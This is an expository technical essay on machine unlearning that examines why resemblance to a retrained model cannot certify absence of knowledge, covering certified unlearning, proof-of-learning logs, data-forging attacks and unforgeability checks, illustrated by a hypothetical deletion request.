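# Why indistinguishability from a retrained model cannot certify that knowledge is absent

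## Why a retrained model became the standard for forgotten data

Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it is as if its developer had never used certain training data. Research on it grew largely out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to demand that companies delete their personal data. Researchers often take that right to cover models trained on the data too, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that this reading is still disputed. Copyright and safety are more recent reasons for wanting a model to forget.

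The owner of a database can delete a single record, but a neural network holds only numbers adjusted during training, so there is no record to delete. Yet the network can still reproduce what it was trained on. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) notes that researchers recovered accurate addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

In a hypothetical case, Ilse Brandt's home address appears in three documents in a language model's training data: a club's membership list, a parish newsletter and a forum post. She asks the developer to remove them. The developer later announces that the model contains no knowledge of where she lives, and offers as evidence that nobody can tell it apart from a model trained without them. How well this evidence supports the announcement depends first on how training works.

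### How a document gets into the weights

A network computes its output from its input by means of weights, numbers that in a large language model run to billions. Training usually starts from random weights. The developer picks a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right ones, and lowers it in many small steps. In mini-batch stochastic gradient descent, the basic form of the method, each step uses a batch, a small random sample of the training data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write the update rule as

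$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{\partial L(M_{w_t}(x_i),\, y_i)}{\partial w}$$

Here $w_t$ is the set of weights after $t$ steps, $M_{w_t}$ is the model with those weights, $x_1$ to $x_b$ are the examples in the batch, $y_i$ is the right answer for $x_i$, and $L$ is the loss. The derivative, or gradient, shows how the loss on one example changes as each weight changes. The rule averages these gradients over the batch and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far they move. An epoch is one full pass through the data. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier on 50,000 pictures in batches of 128, so an epoch took 390 steps and the whole run of 200 epochs took 78,000.

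The starting weights and the choice of batches are random. A random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random draws, determines both, so training on the same data with a different seed produces a different model.

If the parish newsletter appears in the batch at step 1,000, it contributes one term to an average. But every later gradient depends on weights that the newsletter has shifted slightly, so by the end of the run it has also influenced updates from documents unrelated to Ilse Brandt. One method that Thudi and colleagues describe, Amnesiac Machine Learning, records the updates during training and later subtracts those that involved the unwanted data. This removes the newsletter's own updates but leaves the later ones it influenced.

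### The gold standard and its cheaper substitutes

The forget set $F$ consists of the documents in the training data $D$ whose influence the developer is supposed to remove. A retrained model is one that the developer trains from scratch, by the same procedure, on the remaining data $D \setminus F$. Retraining is the standard because data that the procedure never reads cannot influence the weights. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) write in *Making AI Forget You* that, for many standard models, only retraining removes a person's data completely. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) still call retraining the gold standard in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, and *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds that all the methods it surveys aim, explicitly or not, to produce a model indistinguishable from a retrained one.

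The standard is also a clear improvement on asking the model where Ilse Brandt lives and counting silence as success, because it at least sets a definite target. A developer can train a model not to give an address that its weights still hold. This suppression can be reversed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, cite experiments in which a little further training, or merely storing the weights at lower precision, revealed information that had seemed forgotten. They also point out that a lower score on questions about the forget set is not always better. A retrained model may still give partly correct answers, so a model that refuses every question has moved away from the retrained model.

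Bogen and colleagues nonetheless keep the words "gold standard" in quotation marks. Retraining removes what someone can find and delete from the training data, but the new model may still be able to produce the same information from the data that remains.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since it throws away all the earlier training, and deletion requests keep coming. Unlearning methods are therefore divided into exact and approximate ones. Exact unlearning retrains all or part of the model. The best-known method, SISA, splits the data into shards, trains a submodel on each and combines their predictions. When Ilse Brandt's request arrives, the developer retrains only the submodels whose shards held her documents. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model until it is close to a retrained one. *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) explains that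 complete retraining is infeasible when requests need a prompt answer. Certified unlearning comes with a proof of how close the result is to a retrained model. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) lists it as a separate category but also describes it as approximate unlearning with a formal probabilistic guarantee, which seems the better way to think of it.

### What a certificate of unlearning compares

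The idea of certified removal comes from Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, who adapted it from differential privacy, a way of limiting what the output of a computation reveals about any one person's data. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give a more general version. Let $A$ be the training algorithm and $U$ the unlearning algorithm, and let $\bar{A}$ be a reference algorithm that has no access to the forget set. Then $U$ achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if some such $\bar{A}$ exists for which, for every $D$, every $F \subset D$ and every set $S$ of possible models,

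$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\bar{A}(D \setminus F) \in S] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[\bar{A}(D \setminus F) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in S] + \delta$$

Choosing $\bar{A} = A$ makes retraining the reference, and retraining itself then satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$. The definition requires unlearning and retraining to produce models with any given property about equally often. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance.

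In this example, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta$ is ignored, retraining is the reference, and the property is that the model completes "Ilse Brandt lives in" with the right town. If retraining produces such a model 20 per cent of the time, the unlearning procedure must do so between about 18 and 22 per cent of the time. If retraining produces one 90 per cent of the time, because the town is easy to work out from other documents, the unlearning procedure must do so at least 81 per cent of the time. The certificate therefore requires the unlearning procedure to produce models that give the right town about as often as retraining does, even when that is most of the time.

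The definition compares the range of possible outputs from two procedures, not two sets of weights. Guo and colleagues show why a small distance between weights is not enough. In their example, each training point is the only one that affects a particular weight, which stays at zero if the point is absent. An unlearning method that shrinks this weight to nearly zero produces a model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight is not zero can tell that the point was in the training data.

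A certificate also does not show that the model is useful. Radić and colleagues observe that a procedure that ignores its input and always draws from the same distribution can be perfectly indistinguishable from its reference, so they require usefulness separately. They also show that the trained model and the forget set may not determine what retraining would produce. For example, a simple classifier might keep only the lowest positive example as its threshold. Two datasets can share that example but differ in the next one up. Deleting the shared example should then give a different threshold for each dataset, even though the trained model and the forget set are the same.

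### The training log

Without further evidence, outsiders have to take the developer's word for what went into a model. Jia and colleagues proposed a training log, which they call proof-of-learning, as evidence in disputes over stolen models and as a way to check training that a developer has outsourced. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. The log also records which examples were in the batch at each step, digital signatures of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads a checkpoint, applies the update rule to the recorded batches and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The verifier recomputes only the largest updates in each epoch to save effort.

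The match is never quite exact, because hardware and low-level software introduce small numerical differences even when the data and starting weights are identical. The verifier has to allow for this reproduction error by accepting any result within a set tolerance. Jia and colleagues measured the error on their image classifier as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. Recomputing a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Recomputing the entire run, with the same starting weights and batches, gave about 0.95, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. Forcing the software to use deterministic operations reduced this to about 0.57 but lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. A verifier can therefore check individual steps but cannot expect to reproduce a whole run.

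Thudi and colleagues argue against using the same kind of log as a "proof-of-unlearning", in which the developer hands over a log where no batch contains the three documents and the verifier checks it. Proof-of-learning was meant to stop a thief who has only the final weights. In unlearning, the possible cheat is the developer, who has the complete log of the original run and would need to alter only the steps where the unwanted documents occur.

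### Four claims about one model

The announcement about Ilse Brandt could mean any of the following.

- Provenance claim: the developer did not use the three documents to produce this model.
- Resemblance claim: a stated comparison, say 500 questions about where people live, does not tell this model apart from retrained models.
- Absence claim: the model does not contain her address, however anyone questions it, probes its internal workings or trains it further.
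- Auditability claim: an outsider can establish whether the developer used the documents.

Each of the four claims can be false while the other three are true. In the first case, an independent inspector watches the whole training run, so the auditability claim is true.

Only the provenance claim fails if the developer carelessly leaves the newsletter in the training data, but the model is trained on it just once, early on, and later training erases every trace of the address. The model answers the 500 questions as retrained models do, and no probing ever recovers the address, but Ilse Brandt still has a complaint about the use of her data.

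A model can be distinguishable from retrained models even though it knows no more than they do. Suppose a developer trains a model without the documents that contain a person's address, which appears nowhere else, and then trains it to refuse questions about private individuals. When asked for the address, this model refuses, while retrained models without the refusal training guess a town and are usually wrong, so the comparison immediately tells them apart.

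The absence claim can fail even when the model is indistinguishable from a retrained one. For example, the developer may retrain honestly, but a local newspaper article about Ilse Brandt's garden, which nobody thought to put in the forget set, gives her street and house number. The result is a retrained model that can still give her address. Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly unlearned model should be able to give information that is in the remaining data.

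In the final case, no inspector is present. The developer leaves the documents out of training, and the model has no trace of the address and passes the comparison with a retrained model. Everything the developer says about the model is true, but without a trustworthy record of the training run, no outsider can establish that the documents played no part in it.

An audit would also need different evidence for each claim about the model. An outsider with access to some retrained models can test indistinguishability by rerunning the 500 questions. Absence is much harder to establish, because no finite number of failed extractions proves it, while a single success refutes it. Thudi and colleagues argue that provenance cannot be determined from the weights, and conclude that the only claim a developer can offer for audit is that it ran a particular algorithm under outside scrutiny.

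### The inference in premises

The developer's reasoning can now be set out as follows.

Premise 1: This model resembles a model retrained without the forget set.

Premise 2: A model retrained without the forget set lacks the knowledge.

Conclusion: This model lacks the knowledge.

The argument is valid only if the resemblance in premise 1 covers everything that bears on the knowledge in question. A developer can show only that the model resembles a retrained one on a stated comparison, but the conclusion is that the knowledge is absent.

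Forging weakens premise 1. Forging means replacing batches in a training log with different data that yield nearly the same updates, so a developer could pass off an untouched model as a retrained one. If auditors can detect forged logs, an honest log again gives some support to premise 1. A sound proof of the training procedure would support premise 1 more directly, by showing that the model is a retrained one, but it would not support premise 2. Retraining noise, the spread among models retrained on the same data with different random draws, also affects premise 1, because a model can more easily fall within a wide spread. Finite testing can weaken the step from premise 1 to the conclusion. In experiments with invented facts, Yang and Yeung (*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, 2026) found that matching a retrained model on the questions used in training can favour methods that keep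 knowledge of facts those questions left out.

Premise 2 is false whenever a model can learn or infer the address from the remaining data. Developers can test this premise instead of assuming it by using never-exposed models, whose training data did not contain the material.

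## How different datasets can produce the same weights

A training step uses a batch only to compute an average gradient. Two batches with the same average gradient therefore change the weights in the same way, even if their contents differ. Thudi and colleagues (USENIX Security 2022) use this fact to argue that nobody can tell from a model's weights, or even from a full training log, whether the developer used a particular document.

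### A model with one weight

A simple model with a single weight $w$ predicts $wx$ for an input $x$. The loss on an example $(x, y)$ is $\frac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, so the gradient is $x(wx - y)$. Training starts at $w = 0$, with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per batch.

At $w = 0$, the example (1, 2) has gradient $1 \times (0 - 2) = -2$, and the example (2, 1) has gradient $2 \times (0 - 1) = -2$. Either one moves the weight to $0 - 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.2$. So does any other example with $xy = 2$, such as (4, 0.5) or (10, 0.2), because it has the same gradient at $w = 0$. Someone who sees only the checkpoints 0 and 0.2 therefore cannot tell which example the developer used.

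The match lasts for only one step. At $w = 0.2$ the gradients are $-1.8$ for (1, 2) and $-1.2$ for (2, 1). If the real run used (1, 2) again, a forger needs a new substitute, such as (2, 1.3), whose gradient is $2 \times (0.4 - 1.3) = -1.8$. Either example then takes the weight to 0.38. The next substitute is (2, 1.57), and $(2,\ 1 + 1.5w)$ has the same gradient as (1, 2) at any weight $w$. After 50 steps the weight is about 1.99, whether the record contains (1, 2) fifty times or fifty different examples, all with the input 2 and with answers that rise from 1 to about 3.98.

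Substitutes become scarcer as a model gains weights, because a substitute must match every component of the gradient at once. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) studies the same loss for models with several inputs and finds that the exact substitutes for an example lie on curves that take up no volume in the space of possible examples. Near matches are also rare. For ten inputs, the paper's bound implies that at most about one in 9,000 points picked uniformly from a region of radius 10 would match the gradient to within 0.01.

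Adding a bias term, a constant that the model adds to each prediction, leaves no exact substitute. The gradient for the bias is the prediction error, which at the start is $-2$ for (1, 2) and $-1$ for (2, 1). The first example would move the bias to 0.2 and the second would move it to 0.1, so the substitution would be detectable from the bias.

With larger batches, different data can again produce the same update, because only the average gradient has to match. At $w = 0$, a batch of (1, 1) and (1, 3) has errors of $-1$ and $-3$, which average $-2$. A batch with two copies of (1, 2) has the same average error, and the gradients match for both the weight and the bias.

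Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found the same pattern in neural networks. They studied fully connected classifiers, in which every unit takes input from all units in the layer before. In such a network no two single examples have the same gradient. For batches of more than one example, infinitely many exact substitutes exist whenever

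$$db > d_1(d + b)$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $b$ is the batch size and $d_1$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. For 32 pictures of 784 pixels each and a first layer of 8 units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528, so substitutes exist. With 100 units, the right side is 81,600, so the result no longer applies to batches of that size.

But these substitutes consist of arbitrary real numbers, while the pixel values of an ordinary image are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find substitutes that are valid images, and they conjecture that doing so may be computationally infeasible. So exact forging is possible in theory even for some neural networks, but nobody has shown how to do it with ordinary images.

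### Valid logs and forging maps

Thudi and colleagues turn the idea into definitions. Let $g(w, x)$ be the weights that the update rule produces from weights $w$ and batch $x$, and let $d$ measure the distance between two sets of weights. They write a training log as a sequence of pairs $(w_i, x_i)$ of checkpoints and batches. The log is valid with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if, at every step,

$$d\big(w_{i+1},\ g(w_i, x_i)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

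The tolerance allows for reproduction error. For fixed starting weights and settings, a dataset $D$ has a set of valid logs, each made up of a sequence of its batches and the checkpoints that go with it. Thudi and colleagues count a model as one that could have come from $D$ if it has one of these logs. Every model that did come from $D$ has one.

A forging map converts every zero-error log of $D$ into a log of another dataset $D'$ that is valid with tolerance $\varepsilon$. It keeps all the checkpoints and replaces only the batches. If such a map exists, $D'$ forges $D$. If a map also exists in the opposite direction, the two datasets are forgeable.

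In the one-weight example, let $D$ contain only (1, 2) and let $D'$ contain the fifty substitutes. For runs of up to fifty steps, $D'$ forges $D$ with zero error. $D$ does not forge $D'$, because a log of $D'$ may begin with (2, 1.3), whose gradient at $w = 0$ is $-2.6$, and no example in $D$ has that gradient. A developer who wants to hide (1, 2) only needs $D'$ to forge $D$. The developer could even do without a forging map, which has to cover every possible log of $D$, because there is only one real log to disguise.

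By their Theorem 1, two datasets are forgeable with zero error ($\varepsilon = 0$) exactly when training on one can produce the same models as training on the other. If the datasets are forgeable, the forging map changes no checkpoint, so training on $D'$ can produce every model that training on $D$ can, and the map in the opposite direction gives the reverse. Conversely, if training on either dataset can produce the same models, a forging map can match each sequence of checkpoints from $D$ with a sequence of batches from $D'$ that also produces it.

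That second half requires the datasets to share whole sequences of checkpoints, not just final weights, which is also how Thudi and colleagues describe the condition in words. Suppose a model has one weight, and each example adds a fixed amount to it. Starting from 0, training on a dataset with the steps +1 and −1 can reach every whole number, and so can training on a dataset with the steps +1, −1, +2 and −2. But the smaller dataset cannot produce a single step from 0 to 2.

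Zero-error forgeability sorts datasets into equivalence classes. Every dataset in a class can produce the same checkpoints in the same order, so the checkpoints contain no information about which of those datasets the developer used. This grouping fails when the tolerance is positive, because a forging map starts from a log without errors but may produce one with errors, so a second map cannot necessarily start from the first one's output.

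### Why a forged log passes as proof of unlearning

An honest developer who retrains without Ilse Brandt's three documents can submit a valid log of the new run as a proof-of-unlearning. A developer with a forging map from $D$ to $D \setminus F$ can produce an equally acceptable log without retraining, by applying the map to the log of the original run. In the 200-epoch run by Jia and colleagues, each picture appears in 200 of the 78,000 batches, so more than 99 per cent of the log could stay unchanged when one picture is removed.

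The easiest case is an exact duplicate. If the parish newsletter also appears word for word on another website, and nobody has asked for that copy to be deleted, the developer can swap one copy for the other with zero error. Thudi and colleagues compare this to a Lego castle built from borrowed bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants hers back, the builder can give her a spare and leave the castle intact. They compare forging to painting a different brick until it looks the same.

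A developer might do this to save the cost of retraining, or to keep a model they are happy with, since honest retraining may produce a noticeably different one. Dixit and colleagues constructed a one-weight model in which training can settle near either $-2$ or $2$. In a run of 20 updates, changing only the first data point made the weight settle near the other value.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that if approximate unlearning means having weights close to those of some model trained without the forget set, then the original model already qualifies wherever a forging map exists. They also conclude that a log of this kind cannot prove exact unlearning, even though exact unlearning is clearly defined as a procedure.

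### Large batches and the probability of forging

All this requires that forging maps exist for realistic training. Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the probability that one exists. It assumes that $D$ and $D'$ both consist of batches of $b$ independent random draws from the same source, and that the update is an average over the batch, as in stochastic gradient descent.

Let $\mu$ be the mean update from a random batch at a given checkpoint, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the update from a single example, summed over all weights. Averaging over $b$ independent examples reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/b$. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) uses the same relationship to describe the noise in batch gradients.

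The next step uses Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative, the probability that it reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level. For example, no more than a tenth of a population can earn ten times the average income. Applied to the squared distance between an update and the mean, the inequality gives

$$\Pr\big[\|g(w, \hat{x}) - \mu\| \ge \varepsilon\big] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\varepsilon^2} = q$$

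where $\hat{x}$ is a batch. So the original batch produces an update within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ with probability at least $1 - q$. If $D'$ has $n$ batches, the probability that all of them miss is at most $q^n$, and at least one is within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ with probability at least $1 - q^n$. Two updates that are both within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. If $D$ has $\alpha$ logs of at most $m$ steps each, the probability that $D'$ forges all of them with tolerance $2\varepsilon$ is then at least

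$$\big((1 - q)(1 - q^n)\big)^{m\alpha}$$

with $q$ taken at the checkpoint where updates vary the most. Multiplying the probabilities in this way treats the steps as independent, which is a simplification, because the same two datasets supply the batches at every step.

With $q = 0.01$, a substitute almost certainly exists for any one step, and the term $q^n$ is negligible once $D'$ has more than a few batches. But every step in the log needs a substitute, so for a log of 1,000 steps the bound is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. To guarantee success with 99 per cent probability, $q$ would have to be about 0.00001.

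Since $b = \sigma^2/(q\varepsilon^2)$, the batch has to grow as $q$ shrinks. The table below assumes that $\sigma$ is 100 times $\varepsilon$, with only one log to forge.

| Failure term $q$ per step | Guaranteed probability over 1,000 steps | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 10 million |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 1 billion |

The bound gives no information for batch sizes below 10,000. A tolerance ten times stricter multiplies every batch size in the table by 100. The theorem also covers every log of $D$, and there are a great many because a log may use the batches in any order. A dataset of two batches has about a million logs of 20 steps, which makes the exponent $m\alpha$ larger than 20 million.

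Forging may still succeed when the lower bound is useless. Markov's inequality is loose, and the proof counts only batches whose updates are close to the average, while a forger can search for a batch whose update is close to the particular one in the log. Theorem 2 is best read as a statement about the limit of large $b$. If the number of batches, the number of logs and their length stay fixed as $b$ grows, $q$ goes to zero and the probability of forging goes to one, for any positive tolerance.

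Theorem 3 uses this limit to prove that a successful forger can exist. It assumes that the developer can choose the batch size and sample from the source indefinitely, and that each individual data point has zero probability of being drawn. Then, for every positive tolerance, almost every dataset $D$ is contained in some larger finite dataset that can be forged using another finite dataset that shares no data points with it. The theorem therefore does not establish that the developer's own data can be forged, since a great deal more data may have to be added first.

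Real data do not satisfy these assumptions. Suliman and colleagues observe that nobody can sample forever and that there are only finitely many images with whole-number pixel values. The same is true of texts up to a given length. In a finite collection, some items have a positive probability, so a developer who keeps sampling may draw the unwanted document again. The developer could discard it each time, but would then be sampling from a slightly different source than the one in the proof.

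Theorem 3 implies Corollary 2: for any positive tolerance the verifier chooses, there is some dataset whose log could also be explained by a second dataset that shares no examples with the first. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning for mini-batch stochastic gradient descent "is not well-defined over the logs", and therefore not over the models either.

### An early test on handwritten digits

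The theorems don't establish whether forging is possible with an ordinary dataset and batches of ordinary size. To test this, Thudi and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small image classifier, on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They treated one picture as the forget set and randomly selected training steps that had used it. For each step, they tried many random batches without the picture and recorded the smallest distance between the resulting weights and the logged checkpoint.

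With batches of 1,000 pictures, this error was about $10^{-6}$ in 100 trials. It hardly depended on how many pictures the substitute batches were drawn from. Batch size mattered far more, as expected from Theorem 2. The error fell by several orders of magnitude as batches grew to 1,000 pictures, and more slowly after that. Adjusting the best batch one picture at a time reduced the error only slightly, and the improvement levelled off after fewer than ten changes.

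Drawing substitutes from only 1,000 of the pictures produced a larger error, but it was still below $10^{-4}$. If a verifier accepted errors of that size, a developer could claim never to have used the other 59,000 pictures.

These results are much better than the bound in Theorem 2 guarantees, so the bound is a poor guide to what a search can find. But the experiment covered only a sample of individual steps, whereas a forger would have to replace every batch that contained the picture, and it used one small network on very uniform images. The paper presents the results as a starting point and says the attack may not get past every verification scheme. It also never compares $10^{-6}$ with the reproduction error of an honest log, which determines whether that number is small. Suliman and colleagues later made this comparison and concluded that existing forgeries are detectable. Baluta, in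 *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, describes a test for whether a given step has any substitute.

### The same weights with and without the data

The possibility of forging a log matters for judging what knowledge a model contains, even if nobody ever forges one. Two models with the same design and identical weights respond in the same way to every question, every probe and any further training. Anyone can therefore get the same information out of both, even if their developers arrived at those weights by different routes.

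In the one-weight example, the weight after fifty steps is about 1.99, so the model predicts about 1.99 for the input 1. It has learned almost exactly that 1 goes with 2. One of its two possible records contains that example fifty times, and the other has no example with the input 1. After a single step, the weight is 0.2 and the model predicts 0.2 for the input 1, so it has not learned the example, even though one of the possible records contains it. Whether a history contains the example therefore does not determine whether the model has learned it.

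Suppose that Ilse Brandt's address can be extracted from a model, and that some sequence of batches without her three documents leads to exactly the same weights. The model is then identical to one that could have come from training without the documents, yet it still contains the address. This is a counterexample to the developer's inference, at least if "a retrained model" means any model that such training could produce.

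The substitute batches contain the address in disguised form, in the sense that together they have the same effect on the weights as her documents. But someone reading them would not necessarily find it, just as nobody will find the pair (1, 2) among the fifty substitutes. If the address does appear in them openly, then the premise that a retrained model lacks the knowledge is false simply because a model can learn the address from data without the three documents.

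A better objection is that the kind of forging in Theorem 2 has little to do with rare facts. It works because averages over very large batches are nearly alike, so no single document makes much difference to a training step. Thudi and colleagues describe this as similar to "having a very average training run", and suggest that such a run may leak less about individual data points. A model trained this way would be unlikely to learn an address from three documents. It would mostly learn what is common across the source, and a fresh sample from the same source would teach it much the same. Theorem 2 therefore gives no reason to expect that a model which has memorised one person's address also has a plausible training history without it. The counterexample is still possible in principle, which is enough to make the inference logically invalid, but it doesn't show how often the inference goes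 wrong.

If an honest retraining run would almost never produce these weights, knowing that one could is not very reassuring. The natural response is to compare the model with the whole range of models that retraining produces. The certified definitions do this, as does *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), which uses hypothesis tests to refute unlearning claims.

### Does forging make unlearning undefined?

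Thudi and colleagues argue that because some datasets are forgeable, unlearning is not well defined over weights. Whether this follows depends on what unlearning means. If it means that the developer did not use certain data, the claim is correct, and a single pair of datasets, one with the data and one without, that lead to the same weights is enough to prove it. Those weights would have to count as both unlearned and not unlearned, so no rule that looks only at the weights can always give the right answer. In the terms of the four claims about Ilse Brandt's model, provenance is not a property of the weights.

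Closeness to a retrained model is well defined, but forging shows that it can be too easy to achieve, since a developer may sometimes achieve it by doing nothing. How easy it is depends on which models count as retrained, and the definition of a valid log is very broad because it allows any choice of batches in any order. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't restrict the ordering and say that later work could.

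In the one-weight example, the fifty substitutes bring the weight to 1.99 only in the order the forger chose. If a developer shuffled them and trained on each one once, the weight would end up at about 1.70 on average, and the run would not imitate training on (1, 2). Thudi and colleagues took the idea for their search from an attack by Shumailov and colleagues, who had shown that someone who controls only the order of the data can slow down learning, stop it, or teach a model behaviour that is not in the data.

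Thudi and colleagues also give an argument for whole distributions of models. A developer can choose how often to sample each sequence of batches from $D'$ so that the checkpoints follow the same distribution as they would under training on $D$. This too depends on the freedom to choose, because a developer who has to sample $D'$ uniformly at random cannot give extra weight to the sequences that imitate $D$.

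When the tolerance is above zero, a forged log can be valid at every step without describing any run that would have produced the final model. The verifier restarts each step from the recorded checkpoint, so small errors do not build up. If someone trained on the forged batches from beginning to end, the errors would carry over from each step to the next. Dixit and colleagues proved that the final weights still differ by less than the first mismatch between the gradients if the loss is shaped like a single bowl and the substitutes and learning rate meet some conditions, but neural networks do not have losses of this shape.

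Thudi and colleagues reply that computers store weights with limited precision, so updates that are close enough become identical. That is a fair point about the limit, but guaranteeing such closeness requires batch sizes far larger than those in the table above.

Even if one dataset is forgeable, unlearning can still be defined for others. A definition could exclude the cases where forging is possible, just as division excludes zero as a divisor. This would require knowing which cases those are, and Thudi and colleagues admit in a footnote that they have not shown what the forgeable datasets in their existence proof look like. Their conclusion is milder than the corollary. They answer "Not exactly" to the question of whether their work undoes all earlier progress on unlearning, and they recommend restrictions on training that make forging harder and algorithms that outsiders can audit.

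One such restriction removes the developer's control over the order of the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes computing the random seed from the dataset and using it to set both the starting weights and the order. Changing a single bit of one example then produces a completely different order. If a forger replaced (1, 2) with a substitute designed for a particular training step, the substitute would no longer come up at that step.

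Near-copies of the deleted data are harder to rule out in this way. *zkUnlearner* (2025) also uses randomness that the developer cannot manipulate, but finds that this does not help when the remaining data contain a replica, an example with practically the same gradient as the deleted one. A batch containing the replica gives the forged update even if the batch was selected at random. If the parish newsletter survives on a second website with one comma changed, the developer can still use that copy as a substitute when the training order is random.

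## Whether a forged training record can be detected

When a verifier recomputes a training step from a forged batch, the result differs from the logged checkpoint by an amount called the forging error. Recomputing an honestly logged step also gives a slightly different result, because of reproduction error. The verifier can catch a forger only if forging errors are reliably larger than reproduction errors. Thudi and colleagues proved that forgeries can exist for any positive tolerance, but they didn't measure reproduction errors, and researchers have since disagreed about how the two compare.

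### Forged logs as a defence

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether an example was in a model's training data, for instance by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. Suppose such an attack indicates that the parish newsletter was in the training data. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, showed how the developer could respond with a forged log in which no batch contains the newsletter. They call this a proof of repudiation. It only has to raise reasonable doubt that the developer trained on the newsletter, not prove that the developer left it out.

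Kong and colleagues use a faster version of the random search that Thudi and colleagues used, with 200 candidate batches for each forged step. They report valid repudiations for at least 98.8 per cent of the training examples in MNIST and at least 87.8 per cent of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

These percentages depend on what counts as valid. The forged weights have to be reasonably close to the originals, and a membership attack has to give the same answers for both models. Neither test takes into account how much error an honest recomputation would produce. The measure of closeness also makes gaps look small, because it is the squared distance between the two sets of weights divided by the number of weights. For LeNet5, which has about 61,700 weights, a value of $10^{-10}$ means a distance of about 0.0025.

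The method also fails for outliers. Kong and colleagues prove this for logistic regression with one example per batch, where each step moves the weights in proportion to that example's inputs. If only the disputed example has a nonzero value for some input, no other example can move the corresponding weight. So a developer will find it harder to credibly deny training on an unusual document than on a typical one.

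In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used forging to attack checks of unlearning. Their attack replaces each deleted example with its nearest neighbour of the same class in the remaining data. Suliman and colleagues later found that this attack performs about as well as the random search.

### Steps with no exact substitute

*Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (Baluta, 2023) sets a stricter standard. If the developer and the verifier use the same hardware, software and random seeds, a recomputed step should match the log exactly, so the verifier doesn't have to tolerate any error. A forger then has to find a different batch that gives exactly the same update.

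Let $g_1, \dots, g_m$ be the gradients of all $m$ training examples at a given checkpoint. Let $z_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is only in the original batch, $-1$ if it is only in the forged batch, and 0 otherwise. The two updates are equal when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, g_i = 0, \qquad z_i \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

If the only solution is $z_i = 0$ for every $i$, no other batch of the same size from this dataset gives the same update, so the step cannot be forged.

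The earlier swap of (1, 1) and (1, 3) for two copies of (1, 2) gives a nonzero solution, $z = (1, 1, -1, -1)$. When the weight and bias are both zero, the four gradients are $(-1, -1)$, $(-3, -3)$, $(-2, -2)$ and $(-2, -2)$, and their sum weighted by $z$ is zero.

Nobody can try every possible $z$ for a dataset of ordinary size. But if the gradients are linearly independent, meaning that only the trivial combination of them adds up to zero, the step must be unforgeable. Baluta applies this kind of check to the least significant bits of the gradients, and counts a checkpoint as unforgeable if these bits form a full-rank matrix.

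The last bits can be enough because they show whether a number is odd, and an odd number cannot be zero. Suppose that two gradients, written as whole numbers, are (3, 2) and (4, 7). Any combination that includes the first has an odd first component, because $\pm 3$ is odd and adding or subtracting 4 keeps it odd. A combination that includes only the second has an odd second component, $\pm 7$. Neither kind of combination can be zero, so the two gradients have no forbidden combination.

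The check succeeded at every checkpoint that Baluta sampled with 26-bit precision: 25 from LeNet5 on MNIST, 25 from a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, and 5 from a small VGG network on CIFAR-10. It took about 21 minutes per checkpoint on average for networks with millions of weights. Thudi, Kong and their colleagues had used the same experimental set-ups to produce their approximate forgeries.

The result is narrower than the word "unforgeable" suggests. Full rank is possible only if the model has at least as many weights as there are candidate examples, and LeNet5 barely has enough for the 60,000 images in MNIST. Two identical examples have identical gradients, so a single duplicate also makes the check fail. In Baluta's game, the forger can choose only from the original training data, and Suliman and colleagues point out that examples from elsewhere might still match exactly. Baluta also notes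 that another run could reach the same final weights through a different sequence of steps.

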